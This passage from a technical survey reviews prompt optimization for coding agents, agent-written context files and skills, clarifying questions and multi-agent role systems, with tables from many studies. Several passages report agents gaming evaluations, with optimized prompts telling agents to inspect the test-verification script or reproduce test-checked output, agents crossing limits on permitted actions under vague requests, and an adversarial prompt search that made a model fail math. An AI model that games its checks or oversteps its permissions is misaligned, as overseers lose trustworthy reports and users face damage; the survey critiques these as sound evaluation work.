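GEPA's stated goal is the highest average score over tasks, and most optimizers have a similar one. The average can rise even if the agent stops solving some tasks it used to solve. Wang and colleagues ran four optimizers on two harnesses and two benchmarks, and tested the original and final agents eight times on each task. Each of the 16 final agents solved some tasks that the original agent had failed in all eight runs, but also failed all eight runs on some tasks that the original had solved at least once. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage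 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of these changes are due to chance, because an agent with a one-in-eight chance of solving a task will fail all eight runs about a third of the time.

The average also doesn't reflect how results change with rewording, because the optimizer normally tests each task in one wording. A steadier prompt gets no credit for being steady. To change this, a team can score each candidate under several wordings and use a different objective:

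- the average minus a penalty for spread, which is m − λs, where m is the average across wordings, s is their standard deviation, and λ sets how much steadiness is worth
- the worst wording, which is the lowest of the scores

The team also has to decide which text to reword. For most coding agents, it makes sense to keep each candidate system prompt fixed and reword the users' requests, since users phrase them in different ways.

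Suppose a team tests two system prompts on the same tasks, with three wordings of each request.

| System prompt | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 5.7 | 48% |
| B | 55% | 54% | 53% | 54% | 0.8 | 53% |

A leads by 2 points on average, but B leads by 5 when each is judged by its worst wording. With a penalty, the choice depends on λ. At λ = 1, A scores 56 − 5.7 = 50.3 and B scores 54 − 0.8 = 53.2, so B wins. A wins when λ is below about 0.4. An optimizer that tested only the first wording would put A ahead by 5 points and miss A's 48% score on its worst wording.

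The best objective depends on the team's users and goals. A solves more tasks overall unless the third wording makes up more than about 52% of requests, assuming the other two are equally common. A team that knows how its users write can use an average weighted by how common each wording is. The score on the worst wording is a better objective when the team doesn't know the mix, or when it wants the agent to work about equally well for everyone.

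Noise affects the worst score more than it affects the average. If each score comes from 50 tasks with typical noise, the lowest-scoring of three equally good wordings will look about 4 points worse than it is, and the lowest-scoring of ten about 7 points worse. The team should therefore test every prompt with the same number of wordings and rerun the worst one before rejecting a prompt.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, optimized prompts for labelling medical records. They gave equal weight to accuracy and a low flip rate, which is the share of labels that change when the prompt is paraphrased. They compared this with optimizing for accuracy alone, using three models on three tasks. The flip rate was lower in eight of the nine cases, and its average fell from 21% to 13%. Accuracy was lower in seven cases,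 and its average across all nine fell by 3.7 points.

Optimizing for steadiness clearly improved it, but the results don't show how much of the gain would hold up on new records, because the optimizer seems to have chosen its prompts using the same 50 examples on which the final figures were measured. A model can also lower its flip rate by giving the same wrong answer every time. In the most extreme case, the flip rate of Llama 4 Maverick on a yes-or-no task fell from 31% to 4%, while its accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. Similarly, a coding agent that fails every task under every wording would have a flip rate of zero. The worst score across wordings doesn't have this problem, because an agent can raise it only by solving more tasks.

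Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, built the worst-case objective into an optimizer called TARE. In each round, a model paraphrases the current prompt several times, and TARE finds the paraphrase that scores worst. Another model reads the prompt and that paraphrase, then proposes replacements for the prompt. TARE paraphrases each replacement too, and picks the one whose worst paraphrase scores best. A variant learns which parts of the prompt are sensitive and changes them less to avoid altering the task, but this means it tests the most sensitive parts least.

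GEPA can also search for bad prompts if the score is reversed. Agrawal and colleagues used it to find additions that did not contradict the task but would make GPT-5 mini fail competition mathematics problems. The prompt it found placed trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, around the instruction for formatting the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in. Few users would write such a prompt, but a team could search for harmful rewordings this way and add them to its tests.

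### Choices for the user

Whoever runs an optimizer has to decide what feedback to give it. Test output and error messages help the proposing model find the cause of a failure, but they can also reveal details of the tests, which may then end up in the prompt. Counting a run as failed when the agent breaks a rule makes the optimizer less likely to favor prompts that lead to cheating.

The budget depends mainly on validation. Suppose a GEPA search for a coding agent has 50 validation tasks, makes 60 proposals and accepts 20 of them. It needs 50 attempts for the starting prompt, 6 for each proposal, and 50 more for each accepted prompt:

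50 + 60 × 6 + 20 × 50 = 1,410 attempts

About three-quarters of these are for validation. At the average costs Kim and colleagues report, the search would cost about $19 with DeepSeek V4 Flash or $470 with Claude Haiku 4.5, plus the cost of the proposing model. Detecting a 3-point gain on held-out tasks takes about 4,000 attempts, so the final check would cost nearly three times as much as the search. Testing three wordings of every request would roughly triple the cost of both the search and the final check.

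Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) argue in *TextBO* that scoring candidate prompts is often much more expensive than writing them. In each round of their method, a model compares several candidates and predicts which will do best, and only the final choice is actually tested. This could save a lot of money with coding agents, where one test may take hundreds of runs, but the savings depend on how well the model can predict an agent's behavior from its prompt.

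Without a length limit, prompts tend to grow, since the easiest way to revise one is to add a lesson for each failure. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's system prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 195, with lessons tied to named benchmark tasks. The optimized files in *Skill Issues* were on average 27 times as long as the originals. A long system prompt takes up space in the context window at every step, and lessons about particular tasks may not help with others. A limit, such as the ten rules of 45 words each that Akli and colleagues allow, forces the optimizer to choose which lessons to keep. In both of their searches on interview-style problems, the winning list came from a deletion, so removing rules can also help.

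The agent should run on the model that will use the prompt, but a different model can propose the changes. A strong proposer is usually affordable because it does much less work than the agent. In the example above, it writes 60 prompts while the agent makes 1,410 attempts. The exact wording of the proposer's instructions may matter little. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) paraphrased each main part of its proposer's instructions, and its optimizer's results barely changed.

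## Testing whether generated prompts help

A generated prompt can help by raising an agent's average success rate or by making its results depend less on how people word their requests. A prompt that does better on one measure can do worse on the other, as the earlier comparison of two system prompts showed. Most tests of generated prompts measure only the average success rate.

### Repairing and rewriting requests

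Rabbi and colleagues came close to testing the effect on spread, because they started from prompts whose wording they had damaged. They told a small model, Magicoder-7B, to correct the grammar, spelling and typos in the altered docstrings without deleting information or adding code. The same model then wrote programs from the repaired prompts. The table shows the share of problems whose result changed, averaged over ten kinds of damage.

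| Language | Failed before repair, solved after | Solved before repair, failed after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 6.4% | 4.3% | +2.1 points |
| Java | 7.4% | 5.8% | +1.6 points |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 4.6% | +7.1 points |

In Java, the repair broke nearly four programs for every five it fixed, although Rabbi and colleagues call the new failures rare. Some of the fixes and new failures are probably due to chance, which they did not measure by rerunning the damaged prompts without repair. Chance should affect both counts about equally, so the net change is more reliable than either count.

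The repair helped most with stray spaces and altered characters. It did little for synonyms or for text translated into another language and back, because the text was already fluent English with nothing for a proofreader to correct. Sometimes the model moved the text further from its original meaning. Synonym changes and back-and-forth translation are also the most like ordinary rewording, so proofreading is unlikely to make an agent much less sensitive to phrasing. Rabbi and colleagues measured success after each kind of damage, but did not calculate whether the repaired versions agreed with one another more than the damaged ones had.

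The rewriting rules evolved by Akli and colleagues produced larger gains, but the test applied them only to problems that a model had already failed, so it could not detect any losses. On 300 held-out problems from each of two benchmarks, the rules alone fixed 8% to 22% of the failures by the two models they were tuned for, compared with 2% to 8% when the models tried to correct their own programs using the error message. The rules also worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, for which nobody had tuned them, fixing 26 of its 72 failures on one benchmark and 30 of 108 on the other. Self-correction fixed 20 and 22, respectively.

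In the best case, this raised the number of problems that the model Codestral-22B solved from 110 to 151 out of 300. But getting that result requires already knowing which programs are wrong. If the rules rewrote every problem, Codestral might fail some of the 110 it had solved. Suppose a pointless rewording made it solve 20 problems it had failed and fail 20 it had solved. The total would stay at 110, but in a test on only the 190 failures, the rewording would appear to have repaired 20 of them, or 11%.

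Akli and colleagues did not compare their rules with an ordinary paraphrase, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rules and how much from trying again with different text. The method could still be useful when tests can show which programs failed. The study provides no evidence about how much results vary across rewordings.

### Context files written by an agent

Many coding agents have a built-in command for generating a context file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents solve more tasks.

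The study tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and on 138 new tasks built from 12 less popular Python projects. The SWE-bench Lite repositories had no context files, but the developers of the 12 projects had written them. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file that the agent's own command had generated. On the new tasks, each agent made a third attempt with the developers' file.

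| Agent and tasks | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, new tasks | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, new tasks | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, new tasks | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder, new tasks | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average, new tasks | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average, SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | not available |

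With generated files, the average fell by about 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37) and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87), but neither drop was statistically significant. Costs rose by 23% and 20%, respectively, and both increases were significant.

Agents scored about 4 points higher with developer-written files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), which Gloaguen and colleagues report as a relative gain of 7%. The evidence for this difference is modest, since it was one of four comparisons and would not remain significant after correcting for all four. Agents with developer-written files did not clearly outperform agents with no file (p = 0.21).

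With only one run per task, the comparison could miss small effects. If these agents are about as noisy as the typical agent described earlier, the average difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points on the new tasks and ±3 on SWE-bench Lite. Generated files are therefore unlikely to have raised success on these tasks by more than about 2 points.

The agents did follow the files. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the added cost. Nearly all the files that three of the four agents generated contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

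The likely reason is that an agent can already read most of what a generated file contains. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the projects' other documentation after generating the files. With three of the agents, generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. That gain is small enough to be chance, but it fits the explanation and may be why some developers of poorly documented projects report that context files help.

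Changing how the files were made did not clearly improve the agents' success. Files written by stronger models raised the weaker agents' scores by about 2% on SWE-bench Lite but lowered them by about 3% on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2, removing the section about tests had no significant effect on success but cut the average cost on the new tasks from $0.47 to $0.37.

Two features of the experiment may have hidden the benefits of context files. A model wrote detailed, precise descriptions of the new tasks, so a context file had little information to add. Context files might help more with the short requests that developers type. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, but a developer may write a context file to enforce a naming convention or a rule about dependencies.

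### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files, which can come with scripts or examples, on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills chosen or written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain on the 16 software engineering tasks was 11.6 points, one of the smallest for any field.

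In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before attempting each task. It then scored lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points in Claude Code, 11.3 in Codex and 11.5 in Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues found three causes in the trajectories. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and for others, writing the skills took effort away from the task. The third cause, and the only one that is a fault in the text itself, was that some skills contained confident statements that were wrong.

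Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the conditions produced no measurable difference, which makes the gain from human-curated skills look larger than it would on ordinary work. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a library of skills that an agent writes in advance. The loss from self-written skills also depends on the setup. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which they lowered performance by only 1.3 points.

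Generated skills can do much better when a program tests and revises them. *Skill∞* (2026) presents an optimizer that does this, and reports these success rates on SkillsBench:

| Skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Improved by search | 60.7% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent without testing | 42.9% |

The comparison favors the optimizer in one respect, because its skills contain knowledge specific to each task, while people had to write skills for a whole class of problems and reviewers rejected any that gave away an answer. Still, the ranking makes sense if skills help by adding information. A person can add expertise that the model lacks, and a search can add lessons from failed attempts. A model that writes instructions for itself without testing them has only its existing knowledge and guesses to draw on.

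These experiments all measure averages. None of them checks whether a context file or a skill makes an agent less sensitive to the wording of requests.

### Optimized prompts on new tasks

An optimizer usually improves results on the tasks it searches with, so its gains matter only if they carry over to other tasks. Brookes and colleagues tested their own company's optimizer, Artemis, and provide little evidence that this happens for coding agents. On 40 programming contest problems, a new prompt raised an agent's solve rate from 66% to 75%. They report this as a 13.6% improvement, which is relative to the starting rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

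The gain on SWE-Perf described earlier was significant but uneven across projects. The score rose by 7.2 points on the `requests` library and by at most 1.8 points on any other project. For both coding agents, Brookes and colleagues list only the full benchmark, with no separate set of test tasks. They used a second set for an agent that solves school mathematics problems, which gained 26 points on the 50 problems used to choose the prompt and 22 points on a larger set of 300.

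*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tests what happens when new tasks arrive after the search. Three researchers at the company RELAI compared their own product, RELAI-VCL, with GEPA and with Meta Harness, an optimizer that edits the harness's code. Each started from the same agent running GPT-5.5 and had 200 runs to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at the command line. The researchers then added 10 tasks that the optimizers had not seen. They ran every agent twice on each task, so their percentages correspond to these counts of successful runs:

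| Agent | 12 original tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimized | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 7 of 20 | 24 of 44 (54.5%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 (66.6%) | 14 of 20 | 30 of 44 (68.2%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 13 of 20 | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

The researchers conclude that GEPA overfitted, meaning its prompt became too specific to the original tasks. But GEPA's agent succeeded in only one fewer run out of 44 than the original agent. Even on the new tasks alone, a difference of three runs out of 20 could easily be chance. RELAI's own success is also qualified, because its agent succeeded in one fewer run on the new tasks than Meta Harness's did.

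The text of GEPA's prompt is much better evidence of overfitting, because it includes lines that are of little use outside a single task. The first round lengthened the prompt from 5 lines to 103, mostly by adding lessons for three named tasks. The lessons for one of them, setting up a web server, included the usual location of the file that the test would request and the instruction "Always inspect '/tests/verify.sh'", which is the script that checks the result. A second round added the text that another task's test checks for in the output.

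RELAI-VCL's changes did not name any tasks, but they made the agent look for the files that check its work. If an agent can read those files during a run, looking for them may raise its score without making it better at work whose requirements aren't written in a test.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang and colleagues), the largest of these comparisons, found that 11 of the 16 optimized agents had a higher average success rate than the original. The mean change across all 16 was a gain of about 2 points. Judging by the variation between runs, only about five of the gains are clearly larger than chance, all of them from AHE and HyperAgents, the two optimizers that concentrate on the agent's implementation. GEPA's four results ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.7, and none can be distinguished from chance.

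Part of the benefit carried over to held-out tasks from the same benchmarks. Ten of the 16 agents improved on these tasks, and the mean gain was roughly 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 on the training tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents on different benchmarks, seven did better than the original and nine did worse, and the mean change was about −0.1 points. Many of these changes are probably noise, but the results show no sign of a general improvement.

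As a control, Wang and colleagues also gave the original agents generic reminders, such as to check their tools and verify their results. Average success changed by 0.4 points or less in two settings and fell by 1.7 and 4.2 points in the other two. They then separately tested 16 individual changes taken from eight of the optimized agents, and 15 did better than the reminders. A model can easily generate general advice, but an agent running a current model probably gains little from it.

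RELAI's researchers credit their result to rejecting any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues tested a somewhat looser rule on stored candidates from their searches. That rule kept the best candidate in only 6 of 16 groups, while the optimizers' original rules kept it in 15. With few runs per task, a good prompt can seem to break a task by chance, so a strict rule may reject it.

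Wang and colleagues' own optimizer uses broken tasks only to choose between prompts with equal scores. It raised the average in all four settings, by 3.5 to 7.9 points. But they designed it after studying results on the same two benchmarks, so a new benchmark would be a fairer test.

### Does optimization narrow the spread?

None of these studies measures how much a coding agent's results vary across rewordings before and after optimization. The medical records experiment described earlier measured how often paraphrasing changed a label, but it compared two ways of optimizing a prompt and involved no agent.

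Gloaguen and colleagues came close to testing this when they ran two models on SWE-bench Lite, with the original issue texts and with clearer descriptions written by another model. The clearer descriptions raised GPT-5.2's score by 13.8 points without a context file and by 11.9 points with a generated one. For Qwen3-30B-Coder, the gain fell from 16.6 points without a context file to 12.5 with one. A context file might partly make up for a poor description, but changes of this size are within the noise of single runs. The two sets of descriptions also differed in content, since the model that wrote the clearer ones could see the original fix.

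Wang and colleagues report standard deviations that measure how much an agent's total score varies when it repeats the same tasks. This variation was smaller for 11 of the 16 optimized agents, mostly in the two settings where the original agent's figure happened to be high. The study didn't reword the tasks, so these results don't show whether optimization makes agents less sensitive to wording.

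A generated prompt could either reduce or increase prompt sensitivity. If it raises success from 50% to 95%, results have little room to vary, so the spread will probably shrink even if the agent still responds to wording. It can also supply facts that would otherwise have to come from the request. But it can also make the agent depend on particular words in new ways. RELAI-VCL added code that uses keywords to decide whether a task is about editing code or running a service. If a user describes the same task without those keywords, the agent might treat it as the wrong kind of task.

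A team can measure this by comparing the excess changes under the old and new system prompts. The excess is the share of tasks whose result differs between wordings, minus the same-prompt baseline described earlier. Suppose that with the old system prompt, 30% of results differ between wordings and 22% differ between identical runs, an excess of 8 points. With the new prompt, the figures are 26% and 20%, an excess of 6 points. With 500 tasks and one pair of runs for each of the four shares, the 95% margin of error on this apparent 2-point improvement is more than 7 points. The team would need many more runs, and several rewordings, to know whether the new prompt had reduced the excess.

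### An acceptance test for a generated prompt

Before running the test, the team should decide how large a gain it needs and how much extra cost it will accept. The checks below start with the cheapest.

1. **Read the prompt for memorized answers.** Look for task names, exact file paths, expected output and instructions to inspect the tests. A path that every task in a project needs is legitimate, but the answer to one benchmark task is not. Remove such lines and put the shortened prompt through the remaining checks. If its score falls only on the tasks used in the search, those lines were probably memorized answers.

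2. **Use unseen tasks.** Take them from the projects where the agent will work, and choose them before looking at any results. Run the old and new prompts equally often on all of them, including tasks the agent already solves, and use enough runs to detect the gain the team needs. Include a control, such as the old prompt with generic reminders. List the tasks that the agent used to solve and now fails, and rerun them to see which losses are real.

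3. **Use unseen rewordings.** Someone who had no part in the search should reword the users' requests while keeping every fact. Test both prompts with each version, and report the average, the worst wording and the excess changes.

4. **Try a second model.** If the prompt helps only the model it was tuned for, the team can still use it with that model, but should expect to search again after an upgrade.

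5. **Calculate the cost of each solved task.** In the ETH Zurich experiment, Claude Code spent an average of $1.15 per new task without a context file and solved 73.2% of them, or $1.57 per solved task. With a generated file, this rose to $2.04. The search has to pay for itself as well. In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues tested, GEPA's search cost $1,629 and the resulting agent was about 7.5 cents cheaper per attempt. If the only benefit were that saving, it would take roughly 22,000 attempts to recover the cost of the search.

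## Bringing people in: clarifying questions and discussions among agents

A generated prompt can't supply a fact that nobody has written down, such as which time zone determines when the month ends in the monthly report. The agent can ask its user for that fact, or a person can join in while several agents discuss the work. Missing information can make agents less successful. For example, Kim and colleagues found that success on bug fixes fell by about 8 points when requests left out the desired behavior.

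People mostly step in after the agent has done the work. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time. The agents asked for clarification only 1% to 2% of the time.

### From a gap to an answer

Before asking a clarifying question, an agent has to detect that information is missing. King and Flanigan built an agent that does this with a written list. It classifies the user's issue, lists the details it needs (for a bug, these might be the actual behavior, the expected behavior and the steps to reproduce it) and marks each missing one as unknown. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the next action. Usually only uncertainty about the request is a reason to ask the user, because an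 agent can often just try a command it is uncertain about.

Next, the agent has to judge whether the repository contains the missing information. The code will show where the report compares dates, and existing tests may show which time zone the other reports use. But the code can't show what the user wants if the current behavior is the bug.

If the repository doesn't settle the matter, the agent must ask or assume, and many agents assume. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on underspecified requests and reported that 56% to 68% of runs crossed at least one limit on what the agent should do. Hints that an action could do widespread damage barely made the agents less likely to take it. An agent that assumes should state the assumption in its final message so that the user can reject it before relying on the result.

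Finally, the agent should record the answer. An answer about one task can go in a list of requirements that the agent rereads before it finishes. A lasting rule, such as "all reports use New York time", belongs in the context file, where later sessions will find it. Course slides from UT Austin recommend turning repeated corrections into lasting project instructions and deleting outdated instructions, which mislead every later session.

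### How much questions help when a model plays the user

Most experiments on clarifying questions use a simulated user, which is a language model that has the full issue and answers the agent's questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, then tested six models in OpenHands under three conditions. The agent got the full issue, the short version with no chance to ask questions, or the short version with an instruction to question the user. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files to change.

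Asking questions significantly improved the scores of all six models, by up to 74% relative to their scores without questions. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages don't measure how much of the loss from shortening the issue the models recovered. If a model solves 50% of tasks with the full issue, 25% with the short one and 40% with questions, it reaches 80% of its full-issue score but recovers only 60% of the loss. The paper's absolute scores are also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4's score with questions is 41.8% in one passage, but about 62% when calculated from a table.

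*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits the work between two agents. One edits the code, while the other reads the history of the run and looks for missing information. On shortened SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4%, while a single agent that checked for gaps at every turn solved 61.2%. The difference is 41 tasks out of 500, far more than ordinary run-to-run variation. The pair asked roughly 1,050 questions, so the answers almost certainly came from a model rather than a person.

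The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives further figures from the study that show whether the pair asked about the right tasks. On the 344 tasks where the pair asked questions, doing so raised success from 44% to 66%: it solved 227, compared with 153 (found by subtraction) for an agent that could not ask. On the other 156 tasks, the pair lost almost nothing by not asking, solving 120 compared with 121. With Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4%, but it asked questions on 87% of all tasks and asked the user nearly nine each time, compared with three for Sonnet.

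It is less clear whether a second agent is necessary. The blog post gives 70.4% as the score with the full issue, but another summary of *Ask or Assume?* attributes that score to an agent that had to question the user before starting. If that summary is right, requiring questions worked as well as using two agents, and the pair's advantage was that it interrupted the user less often.

King and Flanigan tested agents that start from a single vague sentence. They based each opening request on the issue's title and removed details that would let an agent skip the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B played the user and could see the full issue, and a second pass removed invented claims, such as that the user had run the code. The table shows the share of the 500 tasks that each agent solved.

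| Model | Standard OpenHands | OpenHands designed to ask | Agent with a list of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

All three agents had the same messaging tool, but standard OpenHands rarely used it to ask for information. The list of unknowns raised the average score by only 2.8 points over the agent designed to ask, and it lowered Devstral's score. The agents that asked did not cost more to run, because they took fewer steps than standard OpenHands.

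On a sample of 50 tasks, King and Flanigan then replaced every reply with a message that the user was unavailable. Success fell by 10 to 28 points. Some of the smaller drops could be chance, but all four models did worse, so the replies mattered.

Teams would probably see smaller gains than these with ordinary requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each summary so abstract that an agent could not solve the issue from it. The more realistic short requests in RealSWE lowered success by only 6.4 points on average, so even perfect answers could recover only about that much. *ClarEval* (2026) likewise adds ambiguity to short programming problems. According to the blog post, success was 9% on the ambiguous problems and 89% after full clarification. The post suggests telling agents in AGENTS.md that guessing fails 91% of the time, but that figure describes problems that researchers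 made ambiguous on purpose.

### Whether an agent asks depends on its prompt

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether agents can tell complete requests from incomplete ones. They gave each agent either the full or the shortened issue, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask if anything was unclear, and the moderate one was to check carefully for missing details first. The strong one told the agent that success depended on having all the details. Each cell shows how often the agent failed to ask about a shortened issue, then how often it asked about a full one.

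| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask clarifying questions made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask far more often and DeepSeek-V2 far less often. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A team that relies on questions to make up for vague requests therefore depends on the prompt that triggers them, and has to retest that prompt after changing models.

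The three instructions compared in the table differ in content as well as tone, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, which penalizes an agent that explores the code before asking. The harness can affect the result too. Scale AI, which builds a benchmark of when agents ask for help, treats the ability to ask at the right time as a property of the whole agentic system and has compared five harnesses on it.

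### Questions that help and questions that waste time

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily get an agent more information. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet by their measure the two models obtained almost the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the repository first and asked only for what it didn't contain. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the code.

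When the user did name the files to change, weaker models benefited most. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13.2% of tasks with this information and 4.6% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67.2% with it and 60.8% without it, while Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with it. Qwen often searched the repository for the location even after the user had provided it. The tasks with and without this information were different, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the answer, but they are consistent with the idea that a strong agent should rarely need to ask where the code is.

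A good clarifying question is one the user can answer and whose answer would change the patch. King and Flanigan describe a function that was supposed to accept either nothing or a set (a collection without duplicates). Their agent asked what should happen with any other input and proposed converting it to a set. The user said the function should raise an error instead. The agent they compared it with assumed callers would always pass a set, which was not what the user intended.

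Asking more questions can also leave the important one unanswered. In another example, fixing a small bug only required raising an error for improper input. GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered two. GPT-5 didn't repeat its unanswered question about improper input, and wrote code that silently ignored such input. GPT-5 mini asked two clear questions about the same bug.

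*ClarEval* reports a similar contrast. When asked to "organize" a list, GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting it. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle an ID, and did not get to the sorting order until its third turn.

### When requirements arrive one at a time

A user who answers questions may still reveal the requirements gradually. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks. A model with the complete instructions, either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, again played the user. It opened with a vague request, read the agent's code with search commands, and added requirements in short, critical messages until it had covered them all. The researchers based this behavior on the most common type of user in SWE-chat.

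| Model | Full instructions at once | Gradual requirements | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The halving of the two best scores is too large to be chance, but the drop for Sonnet could easily be chance. The experiment compares two ways of delivering the same requirements, and these models did worse with the slower one. It does not show that asking questions is harmful, because it never tested agents given the vague request and no further help.

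Missing information explains only a small part of the failures. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failed runs. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in code for a requirement that the agent had understood, and another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never carried out. Misunderstandings made up 14%. A further 12% were for necessary requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which was not the agent's fault. The large share of forgotten requirements is the best evidence for having the agent write down every answer and check the list before finishing.

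Giving the simulated user a plainer prompt, which let it hand over the requirements when asked, roughly halved the number of exchanges for four of the five agents. Four agents also solved more tasks, although each gain was small enough to be chance. Even then, Opus 4.8 solved only 29.3%, so the slow delivery of requirements may not explain all of its loss. Changing the simulated user's model from Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 made conversations with most agents much longer. It also raised Opus 4.8's score from 22.7% to 30.7%, though this could also be chance.

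Unlike people, these simulated users always reply at once, have the correct specification, and never lose interest. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Two other projects come closer to real behavior. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays corrections that people made in recorded coding sessions, and *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* evaluates software agents partly by ratings from their actual users. For now, the experiments with simulated users are good evidence that agents can use a correct answer, but weak evidence of how often a busy developer will provide one.

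### Agents that discuss the work in roles

Some systems split software work among several agents that talk to one another. ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023, are well-known examples. ChatDev imitates a small software company, with roles such as chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. It divides the work into design, coding and testing phases, and in each phase two agents exchange messages until they agree or reach a limit on turns. MetaGPT's agents act as a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, and they pass one another structured documents instead of chatting freely. Researchers still build on these designs. For example, *UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) adds estimates of uncertainty to ChatDev's discussions.

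One language model can play all the roles, because each is defined mostly by a system prompt that specifies the agent's identity, what it should produce and when it should stop. The harness controls which agent speaks next and which messages each one receives. Every additional role therefore adds a prompt that somebody has to write, test and adapt to new models. If a new model independently fails to follow each of five role prompts in 3% of runs, and any one failure stops the work, the system will fail in about 14% of runs for this reason alone.

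*MASLab* (2025) describes such a failure in AgentVerse, which begins by asking a model to list the agents it needs in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 57% of the failures on one mathematics benchmark and 53% on a broad test of knowledge. The researchers chose this model because its results were unusually bad, so the figures don't show what is typical.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines failures across several multi-agent systems, using older models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, among others. ChatDev failed on 67% of a set of programming tasks and MetaGPT on 60%. The paper sorts the problems into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as losing information or working toward conflicting goals; and poor checking of the result.

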